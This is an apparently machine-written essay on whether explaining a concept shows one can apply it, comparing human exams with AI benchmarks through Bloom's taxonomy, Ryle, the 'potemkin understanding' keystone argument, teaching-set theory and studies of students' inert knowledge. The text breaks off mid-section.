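# Does explaining a concept show that you can apply it? Human exams and AI benchmarks

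## What does an exam conclude from a few questions?

An exam tests a small sample of a subject, and the examiner uses the answers to draw a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a teacher asks a student what a haiku is, and she answers that it is a poem of three lines, with five, seven and five syllables. The teacher concludes that she understands haikus. He now expects her to be able to pick them out of a page of short poems, write one about rain, and notice that a middle line with eight syllables is too long. She has not yet done any of these things, so his conclusion is based on one correct sentence.

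Teachers judge a student's wider ability from a few exam answers so often that they rarely have to defend the inference. In recent years, researchers and companies have begun to judge AI systems the same way, often using questions that schools and licensing boards set for people. Some researchers now doubt that this is justified. The dispute depends on what justifies the inference when a person takes the exam.

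Inferring understanding from a few questions makes sense only for concepts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" to mean a set of rules that describe objects. The rules for haikus, for example, determine which poems are haikus. Abraham Lincoln's birth in 1809 is a fact, and it implies no rule about anyone else's birthday. One question can show whether a student knows that fact, barring a lucky guess. One question can't cover the concept of a haiku in the same way, because the rules apply to every poem that anyone has written or could write.

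An exam can test only a small part of what a concept covers. With a hundred candidate phrases for each of a haiku's three lines, a poet could assemble a million haikus. A student who judged one every ten seconds without sleeping would need almost four months to get through them, and would still have to judge poems that are not haikus. Every exam on a concept therefore asks only some of the possible questions and relies on an assumption about the rest. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, the assumption is that people get a concept wrong in only a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch these errors.

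Explaining a concept means stating what it is, while applying it means recognising an instance, producing one or correcting a faulty one. For haikus, the step from explaining to applying seems small, since anyone who can count syllables can follow the definition like a recipe. The step is larger for the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of letting money that one has already spent, and cannot get back, influence a decision about what to do next. A student can learn that definition in a minute. But if she then hears that a friend sat through a dull film after paying for the ticket, she can't yet tell whether it is an example. The friend committed the fallacy if she stayed because of the money, but not if she stayed because she expected a better second half, and the definition doesn't explain how to find out her reason.

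### Bloom's taxonomy

Examiners developed the best-known vocabulary for this gap. *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (Krathwohl, 2002) recounts that Benjamin Bloom, then associate director of the Board of Examinations at the University of Chicago, proposed that universities share their test questions, hoping to reduce the work of writing comprehensive exams every year. To do this, examiners needed a common way to describe what each question measured. From 1949 a group of measurement specialists, including Krathwohl, met about twice a year to work one out, and in 1956 they published a classification of educational goals with six main categories: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They ordered these from simple to complex and assumed that students had to master each one before the next.

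In that order, a student who applies a principle correctly must comprehend it, so an examiner who has watched her apply it can credit her with comprehension too. The reverse doesn't follow, but the haiku teacher infers that a student who comprehends a concept can apply it. Bloom's *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* notes that teachers often reason this way, saying that a student who "really comprehends something" can apply it. According to the book, research had shown otherwise, and students apparently also need practice in working out which principle fits a situation.

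Their main example was a study by Horrocks and Troyer, in which more than 100 students took one test of facts and principles about adolescent development and three case-study tests that required applying them. After correction for the tests' unreliability, the correlations between the knowledge test and the case studies ranged from 0.31 to 0.54. Even at 0.54, the knowledge score accounts for less than a third of the variation in case-study scores. The study supports the general warning better than it measures the haiku teacher's risk, because it covers only one subject and tests general knowledge of that subject rather than the ability to explain a particular concept.

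Bloom and his co-authors also defined application more strictly than people usually do. For them, a student shows comprehension when she can use a principle that she has been told to use, and application when she picks the right principle for a new problem without any hint about the method. "Explain how the sunk cost fallacy applies to the friend in the cinema" would test comprehension. "Should the friend have left at the interval?" would test application, since the student has to notice for herself that the ticket price is irrelevant. They divided solving such a problem into six steps, and held that comprehension doesn't require the first four, in which the student restructures the problem, classifies it and selects a principle.

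By this standard the question "Is this poem a haiku?" is fairly easy, because it names the concept. The mismatch between the taxonomy's vocabulary and this report's is even clearer in the 2001 revision. The revisers renamed comprehension "Understand" and included explaining, classifying and giving examples in it, while "Apply" now meant carrying out a procedure in a given situation. In Krathwohl's worked examples, writing a composition belongs under "Create" and editing one under "Evaluate". Recognising, writing and repairing a haiku all count as applying the concept in this report, but the revision would put them under "Understand", "Create" and "Evaluate" respectively.

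So the word "understand" needs care. Krathwohl reports that the 1956 group considered using it as a label but dropped it because teachers who want a student to "really" understand may mean anything from comprehension to synthesis. The revisers also gave up the strict hierarchy and let the categories overlap, partly because explaining something can be harder than carrying out a routine procedure. A student may then manage the procedure but struggle with the explanation, which the original hierarchy made hard to describe.

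The 1956 handbook still gives good advice on testing application. A question has to present a situation that is at least partly new to the student, since otherwise she can remember the example from the lesson. The examiner should also set problems in several situations, because a student's success may depend on which one she gets. Bloom and his co-authors observed that examiners fairly often generalised from a single situation anyway, because application questions were so hard to write. Krathwohl found the same tendency to favour questions that are easy to ask. When people used the taxonomy to classify existing objectives and test questions, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognising and recalling information.

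### Knowing that and knowing how

In *The Concept of Mind*, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something, and argued that the second does not reduce to the first. One of his examples is a boy learning chess. If the boy can only recite the rules accurately, we do not say that he knows how to play; he has to be able to make the moves. Another boy might learn the game by watching, without ever hearing a rule, and we would say that he knows how to play even though he could not state the rules. If Ryle is right, being able to recite the rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how to play.

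The example rests on a general argument about rules. A rule is general and each case is particular, so no rule can contain instructions for every detail that will turn up. Whoever holds the rule still has to judge how it applies to the case. If that judgement consisted in accepting a further rule, the further rule would need applying too, and so on without end. The definition of a haiku, for instance, doesn't settle whether "fire" has one syllable or two. A teacher can add a ruling on "fire", but the next poem may contain "hour", and at some point the student has to hear the line and decide. Ryle's own example is a soldier, who does not become a shrewd general by endorsing the strategic principles of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, because he must also be competent to apply them.

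Ryle's view prevailed among philosophers for decades, but it has had serious opponents since 2001, when Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended intellectualism. On their account, knowing how to do something is knowing the fact that a certain way is a way to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the standard difficulty. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that this is a way in which she could swim too. The learner now knows the relevant fact but might still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists answer that she grasps the fact only as an onlooker, and that knowing how requires grasping it in a practical way that goes with being able to act on it. Critics find this notion of practical grasp obscure, or suspect that it is know-how under another name.

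This dispute matters less to an examiner than it seems to, because intellectualists who give this answer concede that the learner can repeat a true statement about swimming and still be unable to swim. The disagreement is about whether what she lacks is itself a kind of factual knowledge.

Ryle's argument shows that a person could state a rule and fail to apply it, but not how often that happens. A teacher setting an exam can accept the risk if it is small enough. The risk probably differs a good deal between concepts. It is likely small where the definition is nearly a procedure, as with haikus, and large where applying the concept mostly means judging the situation, as with strategy or the friend in the cinema.

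### The same exams for machines

A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to continue a given text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks (called items) with a rule for scoring the answers.

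Benchmarks are older than language models, but people used to draw narrower conclusions from the scores. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of a program that detects disease in X-ray images. If it does well on a test set, its makers expect it to do well on similar images, but nobody concludes that it understands vision. With language models, researchers began to treat a good score as evidence that the system understands the concepts behind the questions, as the haiku teacher does with his student.

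The questions encouraged this because many of them came from exams for people. Mancoridis and colleagues list among the sources Advanced Placement exams, which US secondary-school students take for university credit, the SAT, which US universities use in admissions, and medical examinations. The most widely quoted of these collections is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, many of them from practice material for human exams. Such questions come with an answer key and, more usefully, people already know, or think they know, what passing the exam shows about a person.

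Models now score at or near the top of many such tests. The Korea Times, in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (20 November 2026), reported that Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when a reporter gave it the English reading and mathematics papers of South Korea's university entrance exam. The model took less than five minutes by its own estimate, and the newspaper checked the answers against the official key. The trial was not a controlled experiment. It left out the listening section, and the model ran computer code to check two of its mathematics answers, which students cannot do in the exam. In the same trial, the free version of ChatGPT answered every English question correctly but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics.

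A Korean student with full marks on those papers would have shown years of preparation, and a university would confidently expect her to do much else well. It is less clear what else to expect of the model. Some evaluators have moved away from exam-style questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, lists MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and the 2025 questions of an American mathematics competition as "legacy" evaluations. Most of the company's current index consists of tasks from office work, programming and science.

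A model can also score highly on easy questions and still answer them inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study dated 24 November 2026, contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a success required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the question, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Random errors explain part of that drop, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers had to do with seeing rather than with concepts. Still, an examiner would assume that a student with full marks in mathematics can count mugs.

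When a person explains a concept correctly or passes a short exam on it, is the examiner right to conclude that she can apply it? If so, do the examiner's reasons still hold when a language model gives the same answers?

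## Why can a handful of right answers be enough?

The haiku teacher assumes that his student's one correct sentence rules out every likely misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues turn this assumption into a formal argument. A little notation makes it easy to see where the argument depends on facts about people.

They write X for the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For haikus, X contains every poem that someone might present as a haiku and every sentence that someone might offer as a definition of one. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string in X that is valid on that interpretation and 0 to each string that is not. Exactly one interpretation, called f∗, is correct. Any interpretation that differs from f∗ on even one string is a misunderstanding.

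F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, including the correct one, f∗, and all the human misunderstandings. An exam is a set S of strings, and the student judges each one valid or invalid. Mancoridis and colleagues call S a keystone set if it is a minimal set such that any f in F_h with f(x) = f∗(x) for every x in S must equal f∗. In other words, nobody with a wrong interpretation gets all of S right, so the examiner can rule out every human misunderstanding without testing the student on a million poems.

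This saves him work only if F_h is small or orderly. The paper's example is someone who believes that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables. Her haikus will all be wrong in the same way, so one is enough to reveal her mistake. Whether human errors are that regular is a question for experiments, but we can first try the argument on a small example.

### A two-question exam on haikus

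Suppose people misread the haiku rule in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some think any three-line poem is a haiku, and some think any 17-syllable poem is one.

The first item on the exam is the poem "Rain taps on the roof / the gutter fills and overflows / we move the buckets". Its middle line has eight syllables, so it is not a haiku. A student who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 accepts it, and so does a student who accepts any three lines. The student who only counts to 17 rejects it because it has 18 syllables, which is the right answer for a bad reason. The second item is "Rain came in under the door as we slept / and it soaked all of the rug". It has 17 syllables but only two lines, so the student who counts to 17 accepts it and the other two reject it.

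A student who rejects both poems therefore holds none of the three misreadings, which leaves only the correct interpretation. The two poems form a keystone set, and no single poem could replace them. A genuine haiku can't expose a student who accepts any three lines, because she classifies every genuine haiku correctly, so the single poem would have to be a false haiku. To expose a student who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5, it would have to follow that pattern. But then it would have 18 syllables, and a student who checks only for 17 syllables in total would correctly reject it.

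Other pairs also work. For example, the student who believes in 5-8-5 will wrongly reject a genuine haiku, and the other two will wrongly accept a poem with lines of seven, five and five syllables.

Without the assumption about how people go wrong, no exam shorter than the full list of strings can establish that a candidate has the concept. If the candidate might label each of ten strings 1 or 0 in any combination, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible interpretations. Two right answers settle two of the strings and leave 256 interpretations, 255 of them wrong. Each further right answer halves the number, but after nine right answers there are still two interpretations left, and they disagree about the tenth string.

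The two right answers are the same in both cases. They are enough for the haiku student because the examiner already knew she would hold one of four interpretations.

### When the exam works for a model

Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the set of ways any possible language model could interpret the concept. For example, a model could apply the 5-7-5 pattern correctly to poems about the weather but accept any three lines about anything else as a haiku. Both poems on the exam are about rain, so the model correctly rejects both and gets full marks. But when a user shows it "The train is late / the board is blank / we wait in line", which has four syllables per line, the model calls it a haiku.

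The table lists which rules accept which poems as haikus. The correct answer is "no" each time.

| Rule | Gutter poem (5-8-5) | Rug poem (two lines, 17 syllables) | Train poem (4-4-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | no | no | no |
| 5-8-5 | yes | no | no |
| Any three lines | yes | no | yes |
| Any 17 syllables | no | yes | no |
| Weather rule | no | no | yes |

A model in this position has what the authors call potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly gave an illusion of substance. Its interpretation agrees with f∗ on every string in a keystone set but differs from it on at least one other string. They call each string the model gets wrong, such as the train poem, a potemkin.

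A model could also pass with a cruder rule. Neither poem on the exam is a haiku, so a model that answers "no" to everything gets full marks, but it would then reject every real haiku. A teacher can ignore this possibility with students, because no student believes that there are no haikus. With a model, the teacher would at least have to consider it, and could rule it out by using the other pair of poems, which includes a real haiku.

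The paper's main result is that keystones are a valid test for language models if F_l = F_h. This is correct, because if models can hold only the interpretations that people can hold, a perfect score proves the same thing about a model as it does about a person. But the two sets don't have to be equal. Suppose models are prone to only two misreadings, the 5-8-5 pattern and a belief, which no person has, that any poem containing the word "rain" is a haiku. F_l and F_h then differ, since people and models each make mistakes that the other doesn't. The exam is still valid for the models, because the gutter poem exposes both of their misreadings.

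The exam requires every wrong interpretation in F_l to differ from f∗ on at least one item in S. This always holds if models make exactly the mistakes humans make, or only some of them, but it can also hold when models make mistakes that humans don't.

In their abstract, Mancoridis and colleagues go further than their formal result, writing that such benchmarks are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts in ways that mirror human misunderstandings. But to show that an exam fails, a researcher has to find models that pass it and still have the concept wrong. Finding that models make mistakes humans don't isn't enough, because the exam may catch those mistakes too. The paper's corollary does use this standard, since it treats keystones as invalid tests of models when a model has potemkin understanding, and the experiments look for such cases.

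Validity also depends on which keystone set the examiner uses. If he replaces the gutter poem with a 5-8-5 poem about a train, the exam still exposes the same human misreadings, but the model with the weather rule now accepts the poem and fails. So two exams can be equally good for people while only one of them works for a given model, and the examiner couldn't tell which one from the students' results.

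Comparing F_h with F_l is also difficult because the argument that F_h is small rests on the mistakes people make in practice, whereas F_l covers any possible model. A developer could deliberately train a model to follow the weather rule, or almost any other rule that someone can write down. Taken literally, F_l therefore contains nearly every interpretation, so the candidate with 1,024 possibilities is the right comparison, and no exam shorter than X would be valid for all possible models.

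But a teacher could also deliberately teach a child the weather rule, and nobody thinks this invalidates school exams. The fair comparison is between the mistakes people actually make and those made by existing models trained in the usual ways. Whether the condition holds is therefore an empirical question about particular models, and the answer may change from one generation to the next.

If the answer is unfavourable, the score still has some meaning. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model with 95 per cent on a random sample of Advanced Placement questions should get about 95 per cent on another sample of the same kind. But the score would not support the examiner's further inference that the model can use the concept in other ways.

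### Older versions of the idea

Learning theorists had studied the same problem from the teacher's side about three decades earlier. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how many examples a teacher must show a learner to single out one rule among several candidates. Their "concept" is a function that labels every instance positive or negative, like an interpretation. A concept class is the set of concepts the learner might settle on. A teaching sequence is a list of labelled examples that fits only one concept in the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for its hardest concept.

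Later work, such as *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (2023), uses the term "teaching set". If the class is F_h and the concept to be taught is f∗, a smallest keystone set is a smallest teaching set with the labels removed, because an examiner asks the student to supply the labels that a teacher would show. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano independently arrived at much the same idea and called the search for the smallest set the "minimum key problem".

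Goldman and Kearns prove that in a finite class of concepts, the teacher never needs more examples than there are rivals to the correct one, because each rival differs from it on at least one instance, which the teacher can show. With three misreadings of the haiku, three items are always enough, and two are enough if they are well chosen.

A few examples can also rule out a huge number of misreadings if the misreadings have enough in common. Suppose every student has a mental checklist drawn from a hundred possible requirements, such as having a title, rhyming or naming a season, and counts a poem as a haiku if it meets everything on her list. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible checklists, a number with 31 digits. Suppose the correct list has four requirements: exactly three lines, five syllables in the first, seven in the second and five in the third. A theorem by Goldman and Kearns shows that five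 examples are then enough. One is a haiku that meets those four requirements and none of the other 96. If a student accepts it, she has no extra requirement on her list. Each of the other four examples breaks a different one of the correct requirements, for instance by having a fourth line, and meets the other 99. If she rejects all four, every correct requirement is on her list. The theorem also shows that fewer than five examples wouldn't be enough.

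They also describe a case in which a small exam is useless. The correct concept accepts every instance, and each rival accepts every instance but one, a different one for each rival. Each example rules out only one rival, so the teacher has to show them all. An examiner would be in this position if each student who misunderstood the concept had a single blind spot that no other student shared. He could confirm a blind spot he already suspected with one question, but to confirm that a student had none, he would have to ask about every instance in X.

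Each exam item exposes certain misreadings, and the examiner wants the fewest items that together expose them all. Computer scientists call this the set cover problem, and they know of no fast method that always finds the smallest set. Repeatedly adding the item that exposes the most misreadings not yet exposed works fairly well, and a few extra questions do little harm. Listing the misreadings in the first place is more difficult, and the keystone argument assumes that the examiner already has the list.

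Psychologists who work on knowledge spaces have tried to compile something like that list. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) review a theory they began in 1985 partly because they found test scores too coarse. An SAT result, for example, was a multiple of ten between 200 and 800, which allows only 61 outcomes. They wanted an assessment to identify a student's knowledge state, the exact set of problem types she has mastered.

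One of their examples uses ten problem types from beginning algebra. If students could master any combination of these, there would be 1,024 possible states. They list only 34, because students can't easily acquire some skills without others. For example, every state on the list that includes multiplying two binomials also includes adding integers. An advanced word problem that requires a system of linear equations belongs to only one state, the one in which the student has mastered all ten types. If the list is right, a student who solves that word problem without luck has shown that she can solve the other nine types too, so that one problem is a keystone set for all ten.

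To find out which states occur, researchers analyze test data or ask experienced teachers questions such as whether a student who has failed every problem in a certain group is practically certain to fail another given problem. Doignon and Falmagne call this work highly demanding. A full algebra course may have 650 problem types and many millions of states, yet an assessment takes only 25 to 35 questions. After each answer, a program updates the probability of every state and picks a problem for which the student's chance of success is as close to 50% as possible. In a study of 210,102 such assessments, Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues put the typical number of states at around ten million and the length at 30 to 35 problems. Even a perfectly efficient series of right-or-wrong questions would need 24 to tell ten million states apart. If every combination of skills could occur, the assessor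 would have to test all 650 problem types.

These 34 states are those of human learners, however. One of the ten algebra types asks the student to plot a point on a graph with a virtual pencil. A language model that produces only text might solve the advanced word problem but be unable to use the pencil. Its state would not be among the 34, so it would be wrong to infer from the word problem that the model can solve the other nine types. This example is trivial because the missing skill has more to do with the interface than with algebra, but the order in which people learn skills may not hold for a system that learned them differently.

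### Slips and definitions

Under the formal definition, an interpretation has to match f∗ on every string. By that standard, a student who understands haikus but miscounts one line in a thousand poems has a wrong interpretation, and so does a teacher who makes a similar slip. If such slips count, then for each poem F_h contains an interpretation that is wrong only about that poem. This brings back the problem of private blind spots, and the examiner would have to ask about every poem. The keystone argument only works if an interpretation is the rule a person consistently follows, with slips treated separately.

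For each problem type, Doignon and Falmagne's model has one probability that a student who has mastered it makes a careless error and another that a student who has not mastered it guesses right. Their theorem that an assessment converges on the student's true state assumes that both probabilities are zero. For real assessments they allow for careless errors, but they advise against multiple-choice questions because lucky guesses would make the result practically useless. The same objection applies to multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU.

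Goldman and Kearns mention another way to relax the standard, by requiring the examples to eliminate only the rules that are not close to the correct one. Such an exam would show that a student is nearly always right, which is all most teachers want.

The same allowance has to apply to models. A model that misjudges one poem may get it right on the next attempt, so showing that it follows a wrong rule requires repeated errors, or errors with a pattern. But if the errors are frequent and have no pattern, it is doubtful that the model has any single interpretation for an exam to test. The formalism gives each candidate one function f, and Mancoridis and colleagues deliberately leave open how to turn a model's output into a value of f.

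Definitions cause a different problem, because a student in the formal argument judges strings, whereas the haiku teacher asked his student to produce one. The closest equivalent in the formalism is to show her the sentence "A haiku is a poem of three lines, with five, seven and five syllables" and ask whether it is correct. This looks like an excellent exam question, because the believer in 5-8-5 would reject the sentence, and the students who accept any three lines or any 17 syllables would find it too strict. That one question would be a keystone set, which no single poem could be.

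However, the definition of an interpretation doesn't link the value for that sentence to the values for poems. A function can assign 1 to the correct definition and also to every three-line poem. A student who memorized the sentence for a test but judges poems by their number of lines has an interpretation like this. If there are such students, the definition is not a keystone set. The two poems about rain are still a keystone set, because she would wrongly accept the first one. Asking her to produce the definition instead doesn't help, since she can recite it. The same worry applies to a language model, whose training data probably contains that sentence many times.

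Mancoridis and colleagues nevertheless use a correct definition as the keystone in their experiments, reasoning that people who can clearly define a haiku understand haikus. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students do memorise definitions to pass exams, and that their paper offers no way to prove that a given keystone set is sufficient. Both objections are fair, although the first needs figures on how many students do this.

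Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first objection themselves. In the conference version of their paper, they say they would be confident about a person who can define a haiku and also give a few examples. They also accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may have to apply it a few times before an examiner is convinced. The formal argument still holds, because a keystone set may contain several items of different kinds, but it no longer supports the haiku teacher, who asked for only one sentence.

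## Do people who can explain a concept apply it?

For decades, education researchers and psychologists have looked for people like Ryle's boy, who can recite the rules of chess but can't play. They often ask the same people two kinds of question about one idea and compare the answers.

### Physics students and a short circuit

In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur (2007) recounts that until 1990 he was satisfied with his introductory course. His students solved problems he considered difficult and gave him good evaluations. Then he read articles by Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes about what students believe after a couple of months of physics. These students could all recite Newton's third law, which states that two bodies always exert equal and opposite forces on each other, and most could use it in numerical problems. But when asked about a heavy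 truck hitting a light car, many were sure that the truck exerts the larger force.

Mazur didn't expect this of Harvard students, so he gave his class the Halloun and Hestenes test, a forerunner of the Force Concept Inventory. One student asked whether to answer the way Mazur had taught or the way the student actually thought. The class did hardly better on the test than on a midterm about much harder material.

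He then began putting pairs of questions on the same concept in his exams, one that needed only the basic idea and one that needed a calculation. The pair in his spring 1991 midterm was about electric circuits. In the simple question, a battery and three identical bulbs form a single loop, and closing a switch opens a path without resistance around one of the bulbs. The current flows through that path, so the bulb goes out. The other two burn more brightly because the battery now drives current through only two bulbs. The harder question required students to set up and solve two equations using Kirchhoff's laws, the standard rules for currents and voltages in a circuit.

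Students averaged 6.9 points out of 10 on the calculation and 4.9 on the simple question. About half (52 per cent) had scores within three points of each other on the two questions, but 39 per cent did substantially worse on the simple question, compared with 9 per cent who did worse on the calculation. Some got full marks for the calculation and nothing for the simple question. Over 40 per cent of the class believed that closing the switch left the battery's current unchanged and just split it between the two paths, yet many of them solved the equations correctly.

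Mazur concluded that students had memorised recipes for standard problems. He found the same pattern in many pairs of questions that semester. Long calculations offer more chances of partial credit, which may explain part of the difference in averages, but not why a student would score ten on one question and zero on the other. Both circuit questions ask students to apply the concept, so they don't compare explaining with applying. They do show that an examiner can choose the wrong application question. A student who believes that the current splits can still solve the textbook problem, so it doesn't expose the mistake, however difficult it is.

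### The definition and the picture

David Tall and Shlomo Vinner (1981) argued in *Concept Image and Concept Definition in Mathematics* that students often don't use definitions even in mathematics, where definitions settle every case. They called the words that specify a concept its "concept definition". The "concept image" is everything a person associates with the concept, including mental pictures, typical examples and habits of calculation. For example, a child who has only subtracted positive whole numbers may believe that subtraction always makes a number smaller. That belief is part of her concept image, and it will mislead her when she meets negative numbers.

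A student can learn the correct definition of a concept and keep a mental image of the concept that conflicts with it. In one of Tall's questionnaires, several students correctly defined real numbers as complex numbers whose imaginary part is zero. By that definition √2 is a complex number, but students often said it was not, including several who had given the definition. They noticed no conflict because the two questions brought different parts of the image to mind. Tall and Vinner give no exact count, but this is the clearest case of students stating a rule and then failing to apply it.

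Tall and Vinner studied limits in more detail. A function f has the limit c at a point a if f(x) is as close to c as we like whenever x is close enough, but not equal, to a. The definition allows f(x) to equal c. But most textbook examples get closer to their limit without reaching it, and teachers say that the function "approaches" c, so many students conclude that a function never reaches its limit. When they showed four such students a sequence in which every odd term equaled the limit, the students insisted that it was two sequences.

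They also asked 22 final-year mathematics students whether g(f(x)) must tend to c as x tends to a, given that f(x) tends to b as x tends to a and g(y) tends to c as y tends to b. Twenty-one said yes and refused to change their answer when pressed. The claim is false. Let f(x) be 0 for every x, and let g(y) be 0 except that g(0) is 1. Both functions tend to 0 at 0, so if the claim were true, g(f(x)) would also tend to 0. But f(x) is always 0, so g(f(x)) is always 1.

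These students had worked with the formal definition for two years, but Tall and Vinner didn't ask them to state it then, and some might have got it wrong. Two years earlier, only four of 70 students in the same survey had given a correct formal definition. Most of the others who offered one described the function as approaching its limit. The students' answers about the theorem therefore show how strong the informal picture remains after long training, but not how many people who can define a limit misapply it.

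A questionnaire on continuity calls for similar caution. Of 41 students with good grades in school mathematics, 35 said that the function 1/x, defined for every x except 0, is discontinuous. By the standard definition it is continuous, because the definition concerns only points where the function has a value. The students had judged by whether the graph was in one piece. At least one English school textbook had encouraged this by calling such a gap a discontinuity and correcting the statement only in a footnote.

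### Knowledge that people don't use

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997), the physicist Richard Feynman describes teaching electromagnetism in Brazil to students who could recite physics they couldn't apply. He gave them strips of polaroid, a material that lets through only light polarised in one direction, and asked how they could find that direction using a single strip. Nobody knew, even when he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. Then he asked about Brewster's angle, and they recited at once that light reflected at this angle is completely polarised, and in which direction. He still had to tell them to look at the water through the polaroid and turn it, and they were surprised to find that the light was polarised.

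Feynman concluded that the students had memorised the phrase "a medium with an index" without realising that water is one. Similarly, a candidate for the engineering school defined diamagnetism perfectly in an oral exam, but couldn't name a diamagnetic substance when Feynman asked him afterwards. The candidate had also told the examiners that light comes out of a sheet of material parallel to its original path but displaced, and had calculated by how much. Yet when Feynman asked what would happen to the image of something on a table if he looked at it through a tilted glass book, he said that the glass would deflect it by twice the angle of the tilt, as a mirror does. The examiners had not discovered these problems, even though they had asked for a calculation.

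Feynman's account is a gifted storyteller's recollection rather than a study. *Feynman and his lectures on physics teaching in Brazil* dates his two lectures on the subject to 1952 and 1963, long before the book came out. He blamed a system of teaching in which students took dictation and almost never handed in problems. His account therefore doesn't show how common the gap between explaining and applying is where teachers do set problems, but it does show that an entire class can have it.

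The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained about "inert ideas", which students take in without ever using them. Psychologists now speak of inert knowledge. *Inert Knowledge* (Renkl, Mandl and Gruber, 1996) sorts the explanations for it into three types. In the first, people have the knowledge but fail to call it up when they need it. In the second, they have stored it in a form that they can't apply. In the third and most radical, knowledge is tied to the context in which people acquired it, and isn't a possession they carry from place to place.

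*Analogical Problem Solving* (Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, 1980) describes an experiment that separates failing to recall something from being unable to use it. Students were asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to send several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road has mines that a large force would set off, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time.

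In one experiment, the researchers told students that the story might contain a hint. Of the 47 who had read it, 76 per cent found the solution or a partial version of it, compared with 8 per cent of 50 students who had read no story. Another 45 read about a general who made the same move, sending his troops down many roads, but to solve a different problem, which was how to stage an impressive parade. Only 49 per cent of them found the solution.

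The success rate fell sharply when the researchers didn't mention that the story might help. According to Pedone (2001), typically about 10 per cent of people solved the puzzle with no story, about 30 per cent with the story but no hint, and roughly another 50 per cent once the researchers gave the hint. So more than half of those who solved it after reading the story needed the hint. Those who needed it understood the story well enough to apply it, but hadn't noticed that it was relevant. Bloom and his co-authors would say that these students had comprehension but not application.

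This result casts doubt on definition questions as a test of application. "What is the sunk cost fallacy?" names the concept, which is a strong cue that the friend in the cinema will not give. However, Gick and Holyoak's students had read only one story a few minutes earlier and had not learned the idea as a named concept. A student who has practised spotting sunk costs in a dozen settings should do better.

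*Hilft Wissen bei der Identifikation und Kontrolle eines komplexen ökonomischen Systems?* ("Does knowledge help to identify and control a complex economic system?"), by Renkl, Gruber and colleagues (1994), compared 18 business students in Munich, who had just finished their degree or were about to, with 17 students of psychology and education. Everyone ran a simulated jeans factory that competed with one other firm. They first had a lesson on basic terms such as costs, passed a test on them and explored the simulation for half an hour. Then, for at least four simulated months, they decided how many jeans to make and what to charge. The business students earned an average profit of 401,000 marks, about half the 804,000 that the psychology and education students earned.

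Renkl and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the game, to explain to an imaginary third person how to make a profit in it, and rated the explanations. The two groups' explanations were about equally good before the game, but the business students' were better afterward. The researchers remarked that the business students couldn't solve the problem any better but could talk about it better. Among the business students, the correlation between the quality of the first explanation and profit was 0.32, but with 18 people, that is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. Profits also varied so much within each group that the study doesn't show that a business degree makes people worse managers. In a replication, *Indeed, sometimes knowledge does not help* (1998), 13 advanced economics students did about as well as 15 humanities students who had taken some economics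 training.

### Applying without explaining

People also often do things they can't explain. English speakers make the plural of "cat" with an s sound, the plural of "dog" with a z sound, and the plural of "horse" with an extra syllable. The choice depends on the last sound of the word, but few speakers can state the rule. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an invented creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two of them. Most of the children correctly said "wugs" with a z sound, so they hadn't simply memorised their plurals. Similarly, of the 21 students in Tall and Vinner's study who gave no definition of a limit, 17 correctly explained a particular limit.

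*On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, 1984) reports laboratory studies of such cases. In one task, participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9,000 tons by choosing the number of workers. They didn't know the rule that determined output. If W is the number of workers in hundreds and P is the previous output in thousands of tons, the next output is 2W − P thousand tons, plus or minus a small random amount. Suppose the factory has just made 6,000 tons and a participant hires 900 workers and keeps that number. Ignoring the random part, output then alternates between 12,000 and 6,000 tons. To do well, the participant has to adjust the workforce to the last result each time.

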